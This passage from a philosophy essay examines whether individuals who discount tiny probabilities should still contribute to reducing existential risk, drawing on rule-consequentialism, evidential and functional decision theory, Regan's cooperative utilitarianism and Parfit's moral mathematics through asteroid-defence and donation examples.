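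A rule that works well when everybody follows it can be disastrous when only some do. Parfit's example is pacifism. If everyone were a pacifist, the world would be peaceful, but pacifists among violent people can't protect anyone. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), therefore ranks moral codes by what would happen if about 90% of people accepted them, which leaves enough people who reject the code to make rules for dealing with them worthwhile. Michael Ridge considers 90% arbitrary and would average the results over all rates of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher, in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, note that the two versions differ on rules about doing good for others.

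They differ about existential risk too. Suppose again that AI safety can use $1 billion in total and that the world's richest billion people ought to pay for it. The table counts only the money the field can use:

| Gift from each person who accepts the rule | Raised at 90% acceptance | Average over all rates from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $900 million | $500 million |
| $1.11 | $1 billion | $550 million |
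| $10 | $1 billion | $950 million |

Hooker's version gives no reason to ask for more than about $1.11. Ridge's version supports a larger gift because it also counts worlds where few people give, although too large a gift would waste money in worlds where many do. Neither version is based on the actual rate of acceptance. If one person in 1,000 accepted the rule, gifts of $1.11 would raise about $1 million and gifts of $10 would raise $10 million.

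One repair is to require more from each donor when few others give, but at 90% acceptance that condition never applies, so the consequences don't determine how much more to require. Podgorski describes the same problem for universal compliance, using Parfit's rule "be a pacifist unless someone else is violent first, in which case do X". If everyone complies, nobody is ever violent first, so the rule does equally well whatever X is, even if X is killing as many people as possible. Hooker would break such ties in favor of the code closest to conventional morality, but that is little help with existential risk, which conventional morality barely covers.

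Hooker's code also includes a rule that requires people to avoid disasters even when this means breaking other rules. Its main use is to stop people from following some other rule, such as keeping promises, when the result would be terrible. To a discounter, giving $10,000 to malaria instead of AI safety doesn't change the risk of disaster, so the rule supports giving to AI safety only if it covers what people could prevent together. Applying it that way again raises the question of whether the individual's or the group's probability counts.

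Podgorski thinks these repairs miss the problem with ranking rules by ideal worlds, which is that no individual can bring those worlds about. An individual can't bring about a world with 90% acceptance either. He imagines a device that releases endless good things if enough people accept a rule to do a jumping jack at noon, and another that destroys the universe if anyone does one when too few accept the rule. The rule has wonderful results at 90% acceptance, so a follower of Hooker must do the jumping jack in the actual world, where too few people accept the rule, and destroy everything. Hooker's disaster clause doesn't help if the good device responds only to a rule without exceptions. Averaging doesn't help either, since wonderful results at high rates of acceptance outweigh a disaster at the actual rate. A rule-consequentialist could let the effects in the actual world override all the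 others, but Podgorski argues that this leads back to act consequentialism.

Less absurd cases than the devices have the same structure. Suppose an asteroid defence program works only if 100 countries pay for it, and five have paid. A rule that every country should pay would have excellent results if 90% of countries accepted it, yet a sixth country that paid would waste its money if no others followed. A rule-consequentialist can add the condition that enough others pay, as long as that condition affects the results at the acceptance rate used to rank the rules.

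Podgorski's objection also threatens Korsgaard's reading of Kant, since such a device could determine whether universal adoption of a maxim frustrates its purpose. *Solving the ideal worlds problem* therefore classes rule-consequentialist, contractualist and Kantian theories together as "pattern-dependent views". Podgorski accepts that a pattern of group behavior can give people reasons, provided the pattern exists or would exist if they acted. So a donor may appeal to what an existing group of donors is achieving, but not to what seven billion donors would achieve.

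### What a rule for risk reduction would require

Kosonen mentions rule-consequentialism as one possible justification for considering the group's chances, and writes that it would "presumably" favor a rule to mitigate existential risks. That rule doesn't specify who should do the work, how many people should do it, or how much they should give up.

The best code would probably send people with unusual skills into research and ask everyone else for money. Where many people are equally suitable, it could use a lottery like the one for Harsanyi's voters. It would add workers until the next one would do more good elsewhere. The right number also depends on what the code's designers assume about the future, a point Tobia makes about ideal codes in general in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*. A code for a century with many new dangers would need more people than a code for a quiet one.

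Hooker's own rule on helping people in need limits how much each person must sacrifice. The required sacrifices may add up to a significant amount, but the limit applies to their total over a lifetime, so nobody has to keep giving each time another gift would do good. Someone who had already reached that limit by giving to malaria charities would have done their share of helping, unless the code reserved part of the required sacrifice for preventing catastrophes.

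It is hard to tell whether the code would do so. If 90% of humanity accepted even a modest duty to give, they could probably pay for every useful malaria net and have plenty left for AI safety. Donors in the world Hooker uses to rank codes would therefore mostly not have to choose between the two. In the actual world there are too few donors to fund both, and the right split for them may differ from the right split for seven billion people. So rule-consequentialism can in principle weigh the two causes, which Kant's test could not, but it does so under conditions the donor doesn't face.

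### From the best rule to the group's probability

A rule-consequentialist uses the group's probability when choosing a code. Ninety percent of humanity, more than seven billion people, could raise the $10 billion that would reach even Buffon's threshold by giving less than $1.50 each. A discounter who compares moral codes therefore can't dismiss existential risk as easily as one who compares single gifts.

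Once the code is chosen, however, the individual has an instruction to contribute, and following it doesn't require any estimate of success. So "the best rule requires me to contribute" doesn't imply "I should use the group's probability". That would follow only if the best code also required people to use the group's probability in their own calculations, which would have bad results. Suppose a $1 billion fund lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a $1 million fund lowers it by 1 in a million. The large fund has ten times the chance of success, but the small one does 100 times as much per dollar. Donors who chose by the group's chance would give to the large fund even when the small one could use more money just as well.

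A better code would have people use the group's probability to decide which problems deserve a common effort, and the marginal probability to decide where the next dollar should go. This works only if they don't round the marginal probability down to zero. The Asteroid case gives a rule-consequentialist a good reason to forbid rounding, because the Earth is lost when every crew rounds down. Rule-consequentialism gives a better argument against probability discounting than for using the group's probability instead.

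That argument judges a way of deciding by what happens when everyone uses it. Parfit similarly required of a moral theory that, if everyone successfully follows it, they achieve its aims as well as they could have. Discounting fails this requirement in the Asteroid case. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, rejects the requirement and argues that morality and every other interesting kind of norm sometimes fail it. If Budolfson is right, a discounter can admit that the Earth would be lost if everyone discounted, but deny that this refutes discounting.

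This defence is most convincing for a discounter whose neighbours will fire anyway, since a world where everyone discounts is then as distant as Podgorski's worlds where everyone does jumping jacks. It is much weaker when most crews discount, because then the asteroid actually hits Earth. Even then, one crew that changes its mind adds at most 0.03 percentage points to the chance of survival. The disaster comes from a policy that thousands of crews share, and one crew can't change that policy unless its decision is linked to theirs.

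## Correlated decisions among people who reason alike

Two decisions can be correlated even if neither affects the other. When people think alike and face the same choice, one person's decision is evidence of what the others will decide. Philosophers disagree about whether a person should act on such evidence. Much of their debate goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

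In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) give a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses or none. You can take box B alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put ten doses in box B if she expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

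Causal decision theory weighs each outcome by the probability that your act would cause it. On this theory you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in box B, and box A adds a dose either way. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. On this theory you should take only box B, because people who do so almost always save ten lives, while people who take both almost always save one.

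Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem, which looks far removed from real choices, has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma between similar people. In his version, two players sit apart and each can take $1,000 or leave it. Each also gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Whether you get the million depends on the other player's choice, which you can't affect but which may well resemble yours.

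Even a very slight resemblance between the players can give an evidentialist reason to leave the $1,000. If the players choose alike with probability p, leaving it is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking it is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it has the higher evidential value once p exceeds 0.5005. Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the two players were.

### Superrationality and the voter's illusion

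The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He compared the choice to an arithmetic problem. Two children in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason alone settles what to do in the dilemma, all rational players will reach the same answer, so they will either all cooperate or all defect, and each of them prefers that all cooperate. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

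He tried the idea on 20 friends. Without consulting anyone, each made a single choice to cooperate with or defect against all 19 others. When two cooperators were paired, each earned $3, and when two defectors were paired, each earned $1. A defector paired with a cooperator earned $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each.

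Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The most instructive player was Scott Buresh, who noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He treated his inclinations as evidence about what the others would do, but he didn't treat his final choice the same way, and he defected.

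Given how the others thought, defecting was the better choice even for a superrational player. If everyone outside the superrational group defects, cooperating pays only when at least seven of the other 19 players reason the same way, since a player earns $21 with seven fellow cooperators and $19 if everyone defects.

Superrational people can act differently from one another by randomizing, as Harsanyi's voters could. Hofstadter imagines an oil trillionaire who writes to 20 people and offers $1 billion to whoever replies, provided that only one does. If they all reply or all stay silent, nobody wins. If each replies with a probability of 1 in 20, exactly one person replies about 38% of the time.

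Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. They had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some students were told that people with long life expectancies tolerate cold better after exercise, and others were told the opposite. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was linked to a long life.

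In the second experiment, 315 students considered an imaginary election. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, two parties had 4 million supporters each, and there were 4 million independents. Some students read that the independents would decide the result, and others read that it would depend on which party got more of its supporters to vote. One vote had the same causal effect in both cases, but more students in the second group said they would vote. They were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters of their party, a mistake now called the voter's illusion. One objection in Wikisum's notes is that a hypothetical questionnaire may not predict real voting.

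These experiments suggest that people respond to correlation, but can't settle whether they should. An evidentialist can approve of voting because it is a sign that similar people will vote, while agreeing that one's vote doesn't cause them to vote.

### When a tenth of the stations decide alike

Suppose that in the Asteroid case 999 other crews will do whatever your crew does, because they reason as you do, and that the remaining 9,000 will stay idle. If you fire, 1,000 stations fire and the Earth survives with probability 1 − 0.9997^1,000, or about 26%. If you stand down, so do they, and the asteroid hits. Your own shot still adds at most 0.03 percentage points, but an evidentialist compares zero with 26%, the chance of success of the policy that all 1,000 crews share. An evidentialist crew therefore has a reason to fire even if it ignores probabilities below 0.1%.

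More generally, if k stations fire regardless and m stations, including yours, share your choice, then the chance of survival given that you fire is higher than the chance given that you don't by 0.9997^k × (1 − 0.9997^m). The table gives this difference in percentage points:

| Stations firing regardless | Only yours | 10 linked | 100 linked | 1,000 linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 26 |
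| 5,000 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 0.66 | 5.8 |
| 9,000 | 0.0020 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 1.7 |

To reach 0.1 points, you need four linked stations if nobody else is firing, 15 if 5,000 others are, and 50 if 9,000 are.

Even a weak correlation between your decision and those of similar crews can matter. Suppose that no crew fires regardless of what you do, and that each of the 999 similar crews has a 55% chance of firing if you fire and a 45% chance if you don't. The chance of survival is then 15.2% if you fire and 12.6% if you don't, a difference of 2.6 points. If the crews' chances of firing are instead 51% and 50%, the difference is still 0.28 points, about ten times what your own shot adds.

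Kosonen offers evidential decision theory as one way to justify looking at the group's chance of success, since it implies that you should reason as if you were choosing for everyone relevantly similar to you. The theory also gives a principled way to decide who belongs to the group, because people count in proportion to how similar they are to you.

Someone who chooses for the group also has to consider what else the group could do. Suppose 100,000 donors have $10,000 each and their choices are perfectly linked. If they all give to AI safety, they lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 on the cautious figures. If they all give to the Against Malaria Foundation, they save about 250,000 lives. With linear returns, the link multiplies the benefits of both options by 100,000, so it doesn't change which one maximizes expected value. It can change the choice of someone who ignores probabilities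 below Condorcet's threshold, but that person would now be giving up 250,000 lives, rather than 2.5, for the 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

### Correlation without influence

A causal theorist will reply that the 26% reflects what your shot is evidence for, not what it causes. Your choice doesn't affect whether the other 999 crews fire, and whatever they do, your shot adds between 0.022 and 0.03 percentage points to the chance of survival. A causal theorist who discounts tiny probabilities therefore stands down whether or not the others fire. Lewis gives the same reason for taking the $1,000, namely that you end up with $1,000 more than you otherwise would.

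Most decision theorists agree with Lewis. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) describe evidential reasoning as mistaking correlation for causation. They instead defend team reasoning, which does not require people's decisions to be correlated.

Evidentialists answer that their method gets better results. In the example, crews who fire live on planets with a 26% chance of surviving, and crews who stand down live on planets with no chance. Leslie (1991) makes the point with a universe in two matching halves, where your double does whatever you do. If you want a bird dead in the other half, you only have to throw a stone in your own. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as causing for getting things done. The argument is persuasive for a perfect double but less so for a stranger, because a stranger might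 do something else and so your throw guarantees nothing.

Evidential theory also has an internal difficulty. If you know your motives before you decide, you may already be able to predict from them what similar people will do, and your decision then adds little evidence. Buresh based his prediction on his inclinations before he chose. Likewise, the students in the cold water could hardly have learned anything about their life expectancy if they had known that they were holding out to get good news.

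Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is meant to count only the correlations that come from shared reasoning. On this theory, your decision is the output of a function, as 39 is the output of dividing 507 by 13, and you should choose the output that would have the best results wherever that function is computed. In Newcomb's problem, you should therefore take box B alone, because the predictor had to work through your reasoning to predict your choice. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, smoking would still be evidence of cancer. That seems to count against smoking on evidential theory, but functional theory permits it because your reasoning doesn't determine your genes.

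In the Asteroid case, functional theory would count crews who work through the same argument as you, but not crews who stand down because, like you, they slept badly. The theory needs an account of when two different minds carry out the same function. This is clear enough for two copies of a program but less clear for people, since Hofstadter's friends all read the same letter and did not all reach the same answer.

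### Hedging, and a very large universe

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right should usually follow the evidential one, even if they think the causal one is more likely. They start from the claim that people should hedge by giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. They then argue that the existence of people who reason like the altruist raises the stakes under evidential theory but not under causal theory.

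Suppose that the predictor with the cures never errs and that you are 5% confident in evidential theory and 95% confident in causal theory. On evidential theory, taking box B alone saves nine more lives than taking both boxes, and on causal theory it saves one fewer. Weighted by your confidence, the gain is 0.45 lives and the loss is 0.95, so you should take both boxes. Now suppose that two other people who think exactly like you face boxes of their own. On evidential theory, taking box B alone now saves 27 more lives, or 1.35 after weighting. On causal theory it still saves only one fewer, because you don't cause the others' choices. The weighted gain is now larger than the loss, so you should take box B alone.

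One objection to hedging is that people should just do what the correct theory requires. MacAskill and colleagues reply by imagining a book from the future that costs $5 and proves which theory is correct. On either theory, buying the book is worse than just making the choice that theory recommends, but with up to ten lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy it.

Someone who discounts tiny probabilities has a different reason to be suspicious of the Wager. If a billion billion people throughout the universe decide as you do, one-in-a-trillion confidence in evidential theory is enough to settle the choice, which looks a lot like Pascal's mugging. This worry is weaker for someone who thinks evidential theory has a serious chance of being right, which is a reasonable view given the long disagreement among experts.

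The argument also assumes that the people who decide like you mostly want similar things. A large universe may contain others who reason exactly as you do but pursue opposite aims, so their success would be bad by your standards. If the two groups were equally large, the effects of their decisions would cancel out. Defenders reply that evolution probably favors some values over others, and that ways of reasoning and values tend to go together. These are reasons to expect some imbalance, but they don't establish its size.

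Caspar Oesterheld extended the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), arguing that if distant agents with different values reason as we do, then each of us should pursue a compromise between all their values and ours, because our doing so is evidence that they will too. Everyone would then gain from help in places they can't reach. In practice, nobody knows what those agents value, so it is hard to say what the compromise requires.

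Agents on other planets also can't fire at our asteroid. Their choices may be correlated with those of a crew on Earth, but they don't raise the chance that Earth survives. A discounter who cares equally about every planet could count the chance that at least one is saved. But with enough planets and independent chances, that chance would exceed the threshold for almost any gamble.

### Donors who have not yet decided

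Donors to existential risk work often read the same books and consult the same advisers, so their choices are probably correlated to some extent. But your choice is evidence only about decisions you don't already know. If you have looked up the size of someone's gift, for example, your own decision to give doesn't change your estimate of it.

In a simple model, your own choice quickly becomes weaker evidence of what others will do as you observe more of their choices. Suppose you start out thinking that any share of people like you, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely to give, and you treat your own choice as one more observation. If you have seen no other choices, you should expect two thirds of the others to give if you give and one third if you don't. Once you have seen n other choices, the difference between these two expected shares is 1/(n + 3). That is about one percentage point after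 100 choices and a hundredth of a point after 10,000. If 100,000 people are still undecided after you have seen 10,000 choices, you should expect only about ten more of them to give if you give than if you don't.

Ten gifts are far too few to reach Condorcet's threshold. At 1 in 10 billion per gift, reaching it takes about 69,000 gifts of $10,000, or $690 million. Even someone who had not seen anyone else's choice would need about 207,000 undecided people with $10,000 each.

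The model may understate how closely near-twins resemble each other. If a donor discounts tiny probabilities and would give only because of an argument about correlation, their decision is good evidence of what others in exactly that position will decide. But there can't be many such donors, because people who maximize expected value will give anyway and most other people have never heard the argument.

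Donors are also likely to overestimate the link. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012) reports on surveys from the 2008 presidential election and several statewide elections in 2010. People tended to expect their preferred candidate to win, and committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30% in their estimates of each candidate's chance of winning. Donors may similarly expect others to find the case for giving convincing.

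Researchers may reach Condorcet's threshold more easily than donors, because fewer linked people are needed when each one adds more. If each researcher had a 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, seven whose choices were linked would together exceed the threshold, provided they didn't all pursue the same mistaken idea. Seven like-minded people who are still choosing a career are much easier to find than 69,000 donors. They could also talk to each other, and if they agreed to do the work together, each would have some influence on the others, which a causal theorist could count too.

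## Cooperative utilitarianism and the obligations of unorganized groups

People can cooperate without thinking alike if each is willing to do their part and knows that the others are willing too. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) builds a moral theory on this willingness. Regan started from two ideas that appeal to most consequentialists. One is that each person should bring about the best results they can in their own circumstances. The other is that any group of people should bring about the best results they can together. Act utilitarianism guarantees the first, but Regan showed with a small example that it does not guarantee the second.

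Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and can't influence each other. The value of the outcome depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each does the right thing by act utilitarian standards, since either would have made things worse by holding back. Each also does the right thing if neither pushes, because a lone push would have lowered the total from 6 to 0. So both can do what act utilitarianism requires and still end up with 6 instead of 10. Harsanyi's voters are in the same position when they all stay at home.

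It seems obvious that both should push, and Regan agreed, but he denied that act utilitarianism explains why. If Poof isn't going to push, for whatever reason, act utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either. It doesn't help to argue that Whiff and Poof must do the same thing because they are in identical positions. Regan changed the numbers so that the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. If the two had to act alike, the most they could get is 3, although they could get 4 by acting differently.

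Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, replied that the original example puzzles theorists but causes no trouble in practice. Whiff has to act on his evidence about Poof, and since both want the best outcome and can see which one it is, each should expect the other to push. The evidence needn't be strong, because pushing has the higher expected value whenever the chance that Poof pushes is above 37.5%.

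This reply is less comforting for people who discount tiny probabilities. Suppose two funders have $500 million each. They can pay for an AI safety project that needs the whole $1 billion and would then lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or they can buy malaria nets, which save one life for every $4,000. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the expected numbers of lives saved are:

| | The other pays for the project | The other buys nets |
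|---|---|---|
| You pay for the project | 1 billion | 125,000 |
| You buy nets | 125,000 | 250,000 |

If both funders buy nets, neither can do better by switching alone. But a funder who maximizes expected value should pay for the project if there is at least a 1 in 8,000 chance that the other will. A funder who uses Condorcet's threshold must be at least 69% sure that the other will pay, because otherwise the chance that their own money is decisive falls below 1 in 144,768. Two such funders might both buy nets because neither is that sure of the other.

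### Cooperating with whoever else is willing

Under Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given how the people who aren't cooperating behave. You start by being ready to take part. You then identify the others who are willing, understand the situation and recognize each other as willing. Next you find out what the remaining people are doing, or how they would respond to what your group does. Finally, you work out the best plan for the willing people given that behavior, and do your part in it.

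If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, each finds that the other is willing, and the best plan is for both to push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff is the only willing person, and the best plan for one person is not to push. Cooperative utilitarianism then gives the same advice as act utilitarianism. Whiff therefore avoids the problem faced by a lone follower of Roemer's Kantian rule, who acts as though everyone were taking part. Regan quotes Colin Strang on a lifeboat that takes two people to launch, so a lone volunteer can only offer to help and wait.

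Regan proved that no theory of the form "do the act that..." can guarantee the best results for every group of people who satisfy it, whatever the group's size. Cooperative utilitarianism can guarantee this because it requires certain attitudes and beliefs as well as acts. Suppose Whiff and Poof are selfish, and each pushes because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him. They get their 10, but Regan doesn't count this as cooperation, since neither was trying to coordinate with the other.

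The hard part is identifying the willing people. Whether Whiff should count Poof as a cooperator depends on whether Poof correctly counts Whiff as one, which in turn depends on whether Whiff correctly counts Poof. Regan first has everyone drop any person who makes a mistake about the group or its best plan. But people can also make mistakes in that check, or in a check on that check. In his final procedure, people keep checking for as long as anyone else in the group does, and drop whoever stops too early. He proved that this ends after a finite number of rounds and that the people who carry it out correctly all identify each other.

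Nobody could run this procedure with thousands of strangers. Parfit found the theory extremely complicated and complained that it still couldn't fully explain how people cooperate. Regan's main concern was to show that the theory is consistent, and he agreed with Harrod that in practice a rough idea of who is willing to cooperate is enough.

### Plans for the willing crews

Crews that maximize expected value don't need Regan's theory in the Asteroid case. Parfit compares people's choices to positions on a hillside, where higher ground means a better outcome. When neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, they are on a lower peak, and either of them would make the outcome worse by pushing alone. A crew in the Asteroid case can always move uphill by firing, because one more shot raises the expected value however many others fire.

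The two funders only needed to trust each other, but a crew that ignores chances below 0.1% will stand down whatever the other crews do, even if they all promise to fire.

Under cooperative utilitarianism, a crew has to compare plans for all the willing crews, so what matters is how much they raise the chance of success together. If nobody else is firing, four willing crews are enough to exceed 0.1 points, just as four correlated crews were. But here a crew belongs to the group because it is willing to cooperate, even if it reasons quite differently from the others. Regan's steps also apply regardless of when people act. A willing crew that has already fired remains part of the group, whereas an evidentialist who knows what that crew did can't treat their own choice as evidence about it.

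This seems to be what a discounter needs, but a group that discounts has its own problem. Suppose 1,000 crews are willing to fire and nobody else will. The last shot adds about 0.022 percentage points to the chance of success, which the group ignores, so it prefers 999 shots to 1,000. For the same reason it prefers 998 to 999, and so on down to none. Yet it also prefers 1,000 shots to none, because 1,000 shots have a 26% chance of success. When the group compares its plans two at a time, its preferences therefore form a cycle, and no plan is best.

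The group can avoid this by comparing each plan only with doing nothing, and giving full weight to any chance above 0.1%. All 1,000 crews should then fire. But this is only one way of discounting small chances, and anyone who uses it has to defend it on other grounds, because Regan's theory only requires people to do their part in the best plan and assumes there is one.

### The miners' rescue

Even when the best plan is clear, it may not include everyone who is willing to help. Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five mistakes in "moral mathematics". One is the share-of-the-total view, that each person who helps to produce a benefit produces an equal share of it.

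In his example, a hundred miners are stuck in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could join three others on the platform, but a fifth person will take your place if you don't. You could instead save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If all five of you go to the mine, your share is 20 lives, so on the share-of-the-total view you should go there. Ten people then die needlessly, because the other four would have saved all the miners without you.

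The view can also lead people to leave a group that needs them. Suppose only you and three others can work the lift, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so the view favors leaving, but then all the miners die and 50 fewer people survive overall. Parfit instead compares what happens if you join with what happens if you don't. Joining adds nothing to the first rescue and 100 lives to the second. Each of the four people in the second rescue makes that same difference of 100 lives, so their contributions add up to 400 although they saved only 100 people. This isn't a problem as long as nobody treats the four figures as parts of one total.

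Regan gives a similar example in which only 60 of 100 people are needed to produce a benefit worth 110 units. If 99 are already taking part, the last person's equal share would be 1.1 units. That is more than the 1 unit this person could produce alone, even though the group already has 39 more people than it needs.

A high chance of success can thus be a reason not to join a group. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions*, a 2015 blog post, describes a demon who will blow up the world unless at least 50 people vote against it, and who will torture one puppy for every vote against. When you arrive, 50 people have already voted against. Voting with them would make you one of the people who saved the world, but your vote would only cause another puppy to be tortured.

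The same can happen in the Asteroid case. Suppose 9,999 crews are going to fire, and the last crew could use its time to save 300,000 people from a flood. Its shot would save only about 120,000 more lives in expectation, so it should go to the flood, even allowing for the 5% chance that the asteroid then kills the people it saves. Crediting the crew with an equal share of the group's 95% chance of saving eight billion people would wrongly favor firing, because that share is worth 760,000 lives. Judging only by what is best for the group doesn't require everyone to join in, since 9,999 shots and a flood rescue are better than 10,000 shots.

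Two other mistakes on Parfit's list bear on discounting. One is to consider only the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal, neither person's act changes whether the victim dies. Parfit held that they act wrongly because they kill the victim together, and that people can likewise have a reason to join a group that benefits others together, unless the group is already large enough. The other mistake is to ignore very small chances when the stakes are enormous or when people take the same chance many times. If every component of a nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, engineers who ignored such chances would soon cause one. A crew that avoids this second mistake will fire without needing to consider the group.

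By 1988 Parfit had decided that the appeal to groups was a mistake, and that the effects of single acts are always enough. If the two killers had agreed to shoot, for example, each had already made the death more likely by agreeing. But he still thought it made sense to say that when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly while the two together act wrongly, just as people who are each weak can be strong together.

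### Whether a crowd can have obligations

Whiff and Poof have no joint decision procedure, so it is unclear whether they can do wrong together if neither does wrong alone. Most sets of people who could achieve something together also lack such a procedure. In 1970 Virginia Held argued that even strangers in a subway car who witness an attack can have obligations as a group. Frank Jackson's "Group Morality" (1987) gives an important reason to take this idea seriously, which is that a group can have an option that none of its members has. If neither Whiff nor Poof is pushing, neither can turn the 6 into 10 alone, but the two of them can do it together.

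*What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) describes two industrialists who own supplies of a chemical. If both release it, they will reverse global warming. If neither does, millions will die, and if only one does, the result will be far worse than global warming. Suppose each is determined to keep the chemical whatever the other does. Given the other's stubbornness, each is right not to release it, yet it seems clear that they should both release it. Dietz concludes that the pair has a reason to act that belongs to them as a pair. He finds it inadequate to say only that it would be good if both released the chemical, or that their stubbornness shows bad character, because the two of them can control whether they both release it. He extends this conclusion to any set of people who could make a sincere agreement and carry it out.

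Holly Lawford-Smith argues that unorganized groups have no obligations, because "ought" implies "can" and only agents can act. She also thinks that talk of such obligations doesn't help individuals work out what morality requires of them when they can achieve something only with others. Parfit similarly thought that only individuals make decisions or deserve blame, and that if groups can't be agents, it is no objection to act consequentialism that it doesn't apply to them.

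### From the group to its members

An obligation of the group affects a donor's choice only if it gives the donor a reason to act. Campbell and Torpman (2024), in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, collect nine working papers on such problems. In one, Vuko Andrić examines four accounts on which an unorganized group's obligations rest on those of its members. On each, the group ought to do something if it would do it, or would be likely enough to, once the members met certain obligations of their own:

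| Account | What each member must do | For a crew in the Asteroid case |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | Help turn the group into an agent that can decide | Help set up a joint command |
| Schwenkenbecher | Work out what the group should do and deduce one's own part | See that the best plan is to fire, and fire |
| Aas | Be prepared to take part if sufficiently sure that others will | Keep the launcher ready |
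| Björnsson | Care enough about what is at stake to notice what helps, and act on it | Look for ways to stop the asteroid |

Andrić points out that if the members' obligations explain the group's obligation, it is circular to define the members' obligations as obligations to help the group do what it ought to do. One alternative is to define them by what would be best for the group to do. But this definition rules out acts that would be best without being obligatory, and such acts are possible for groups as well as for individuals.

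The accounts also have different implications for a crew that discounts tiny probabilities. Suppose nobody is firing, and one crew's radio message has a 1% chance of persuading 1,000 others to fire. Sending it raises the Earth's chance of survival by about 0.26 percentage points, nearly nine times what the crew's own shot could add. So a crew that disregards probabilities below 0.1% has an ordinary individual reason to help organize the others, as Collins requires, even if it sees no reason to fire.

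Schwenkenbecher's account starts from the group instead. As Campbell and Torpman summarize her paper, people can ask which of their own acts best responds to what others do, or they can reason as part of a group and give priority to what the group should do. The two approaches can lead to the same choice when everyone's contribution is crucial, as in the second mine rescue. In cases such as voting or reducing carbon emissions, the individual approach is often inadequate.

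Dietz instead explains the members' reasons by the group's. If a group has a reason to do something, each member has a reason to do their part, but only if the others will do theirs. If one industrialist is going to keep the chemical, the other has no such reason to release it and a very strong reason not to. Jedenheim Edling rejects this principle and argues that a natural revision of it is also unsatisfactory.

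A principle like Dietz's can seem to excuse people too easily, because each industrialist can cite the other's inaction. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, adds a condition. You are excused from doing your part only if you reasonably doubt that the others will do theirs and are also ready to act if they do. The stubborn industrialists are not ready to act, so they are not excused. Neither is a crew that dismantles its launcher because the others are idle, though a crew that keeps its launcher loaded and waits may be. A donor could meet the condition by promising to give once enough others have made the same promise.

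Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen are more doubtful about what willingness achieves. In their paper in the 2024 collection, they discuss cases like Whiff and Poof's and argue that some real climate problems have this structure. They warn that philosophers who recommend a cooperative attitude may be describing a different situation from the original. If Whiff's attitude would lead Poof to push, then Whiff can influence Poof, which the example ruled out. They think the recommendation requires actual influence, and that even then people may not have to adopt the attitude if doing so has realistic downsides.

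Budolfson's argument against Parfit, in the same collection, also challenges Regan's assumption that an adequate theory must lead to the best results when everyone satisfies it. Even if Budolfson is right, Whiff and Poof would still do well to look for a way to reach 10.

### A loose community of altruists

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, is a good test of these ideas because its members are only loosely organized. In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, Dietz (2019) imagines two donors who choose between GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, and a group that campaigns against immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors support the campaign, it succeeds and lifts millions out of poverty, but one donation alone achieves nothing. When both give to GiveDirectly,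 each does the most good they can given the other's choice, but millions stay poor.

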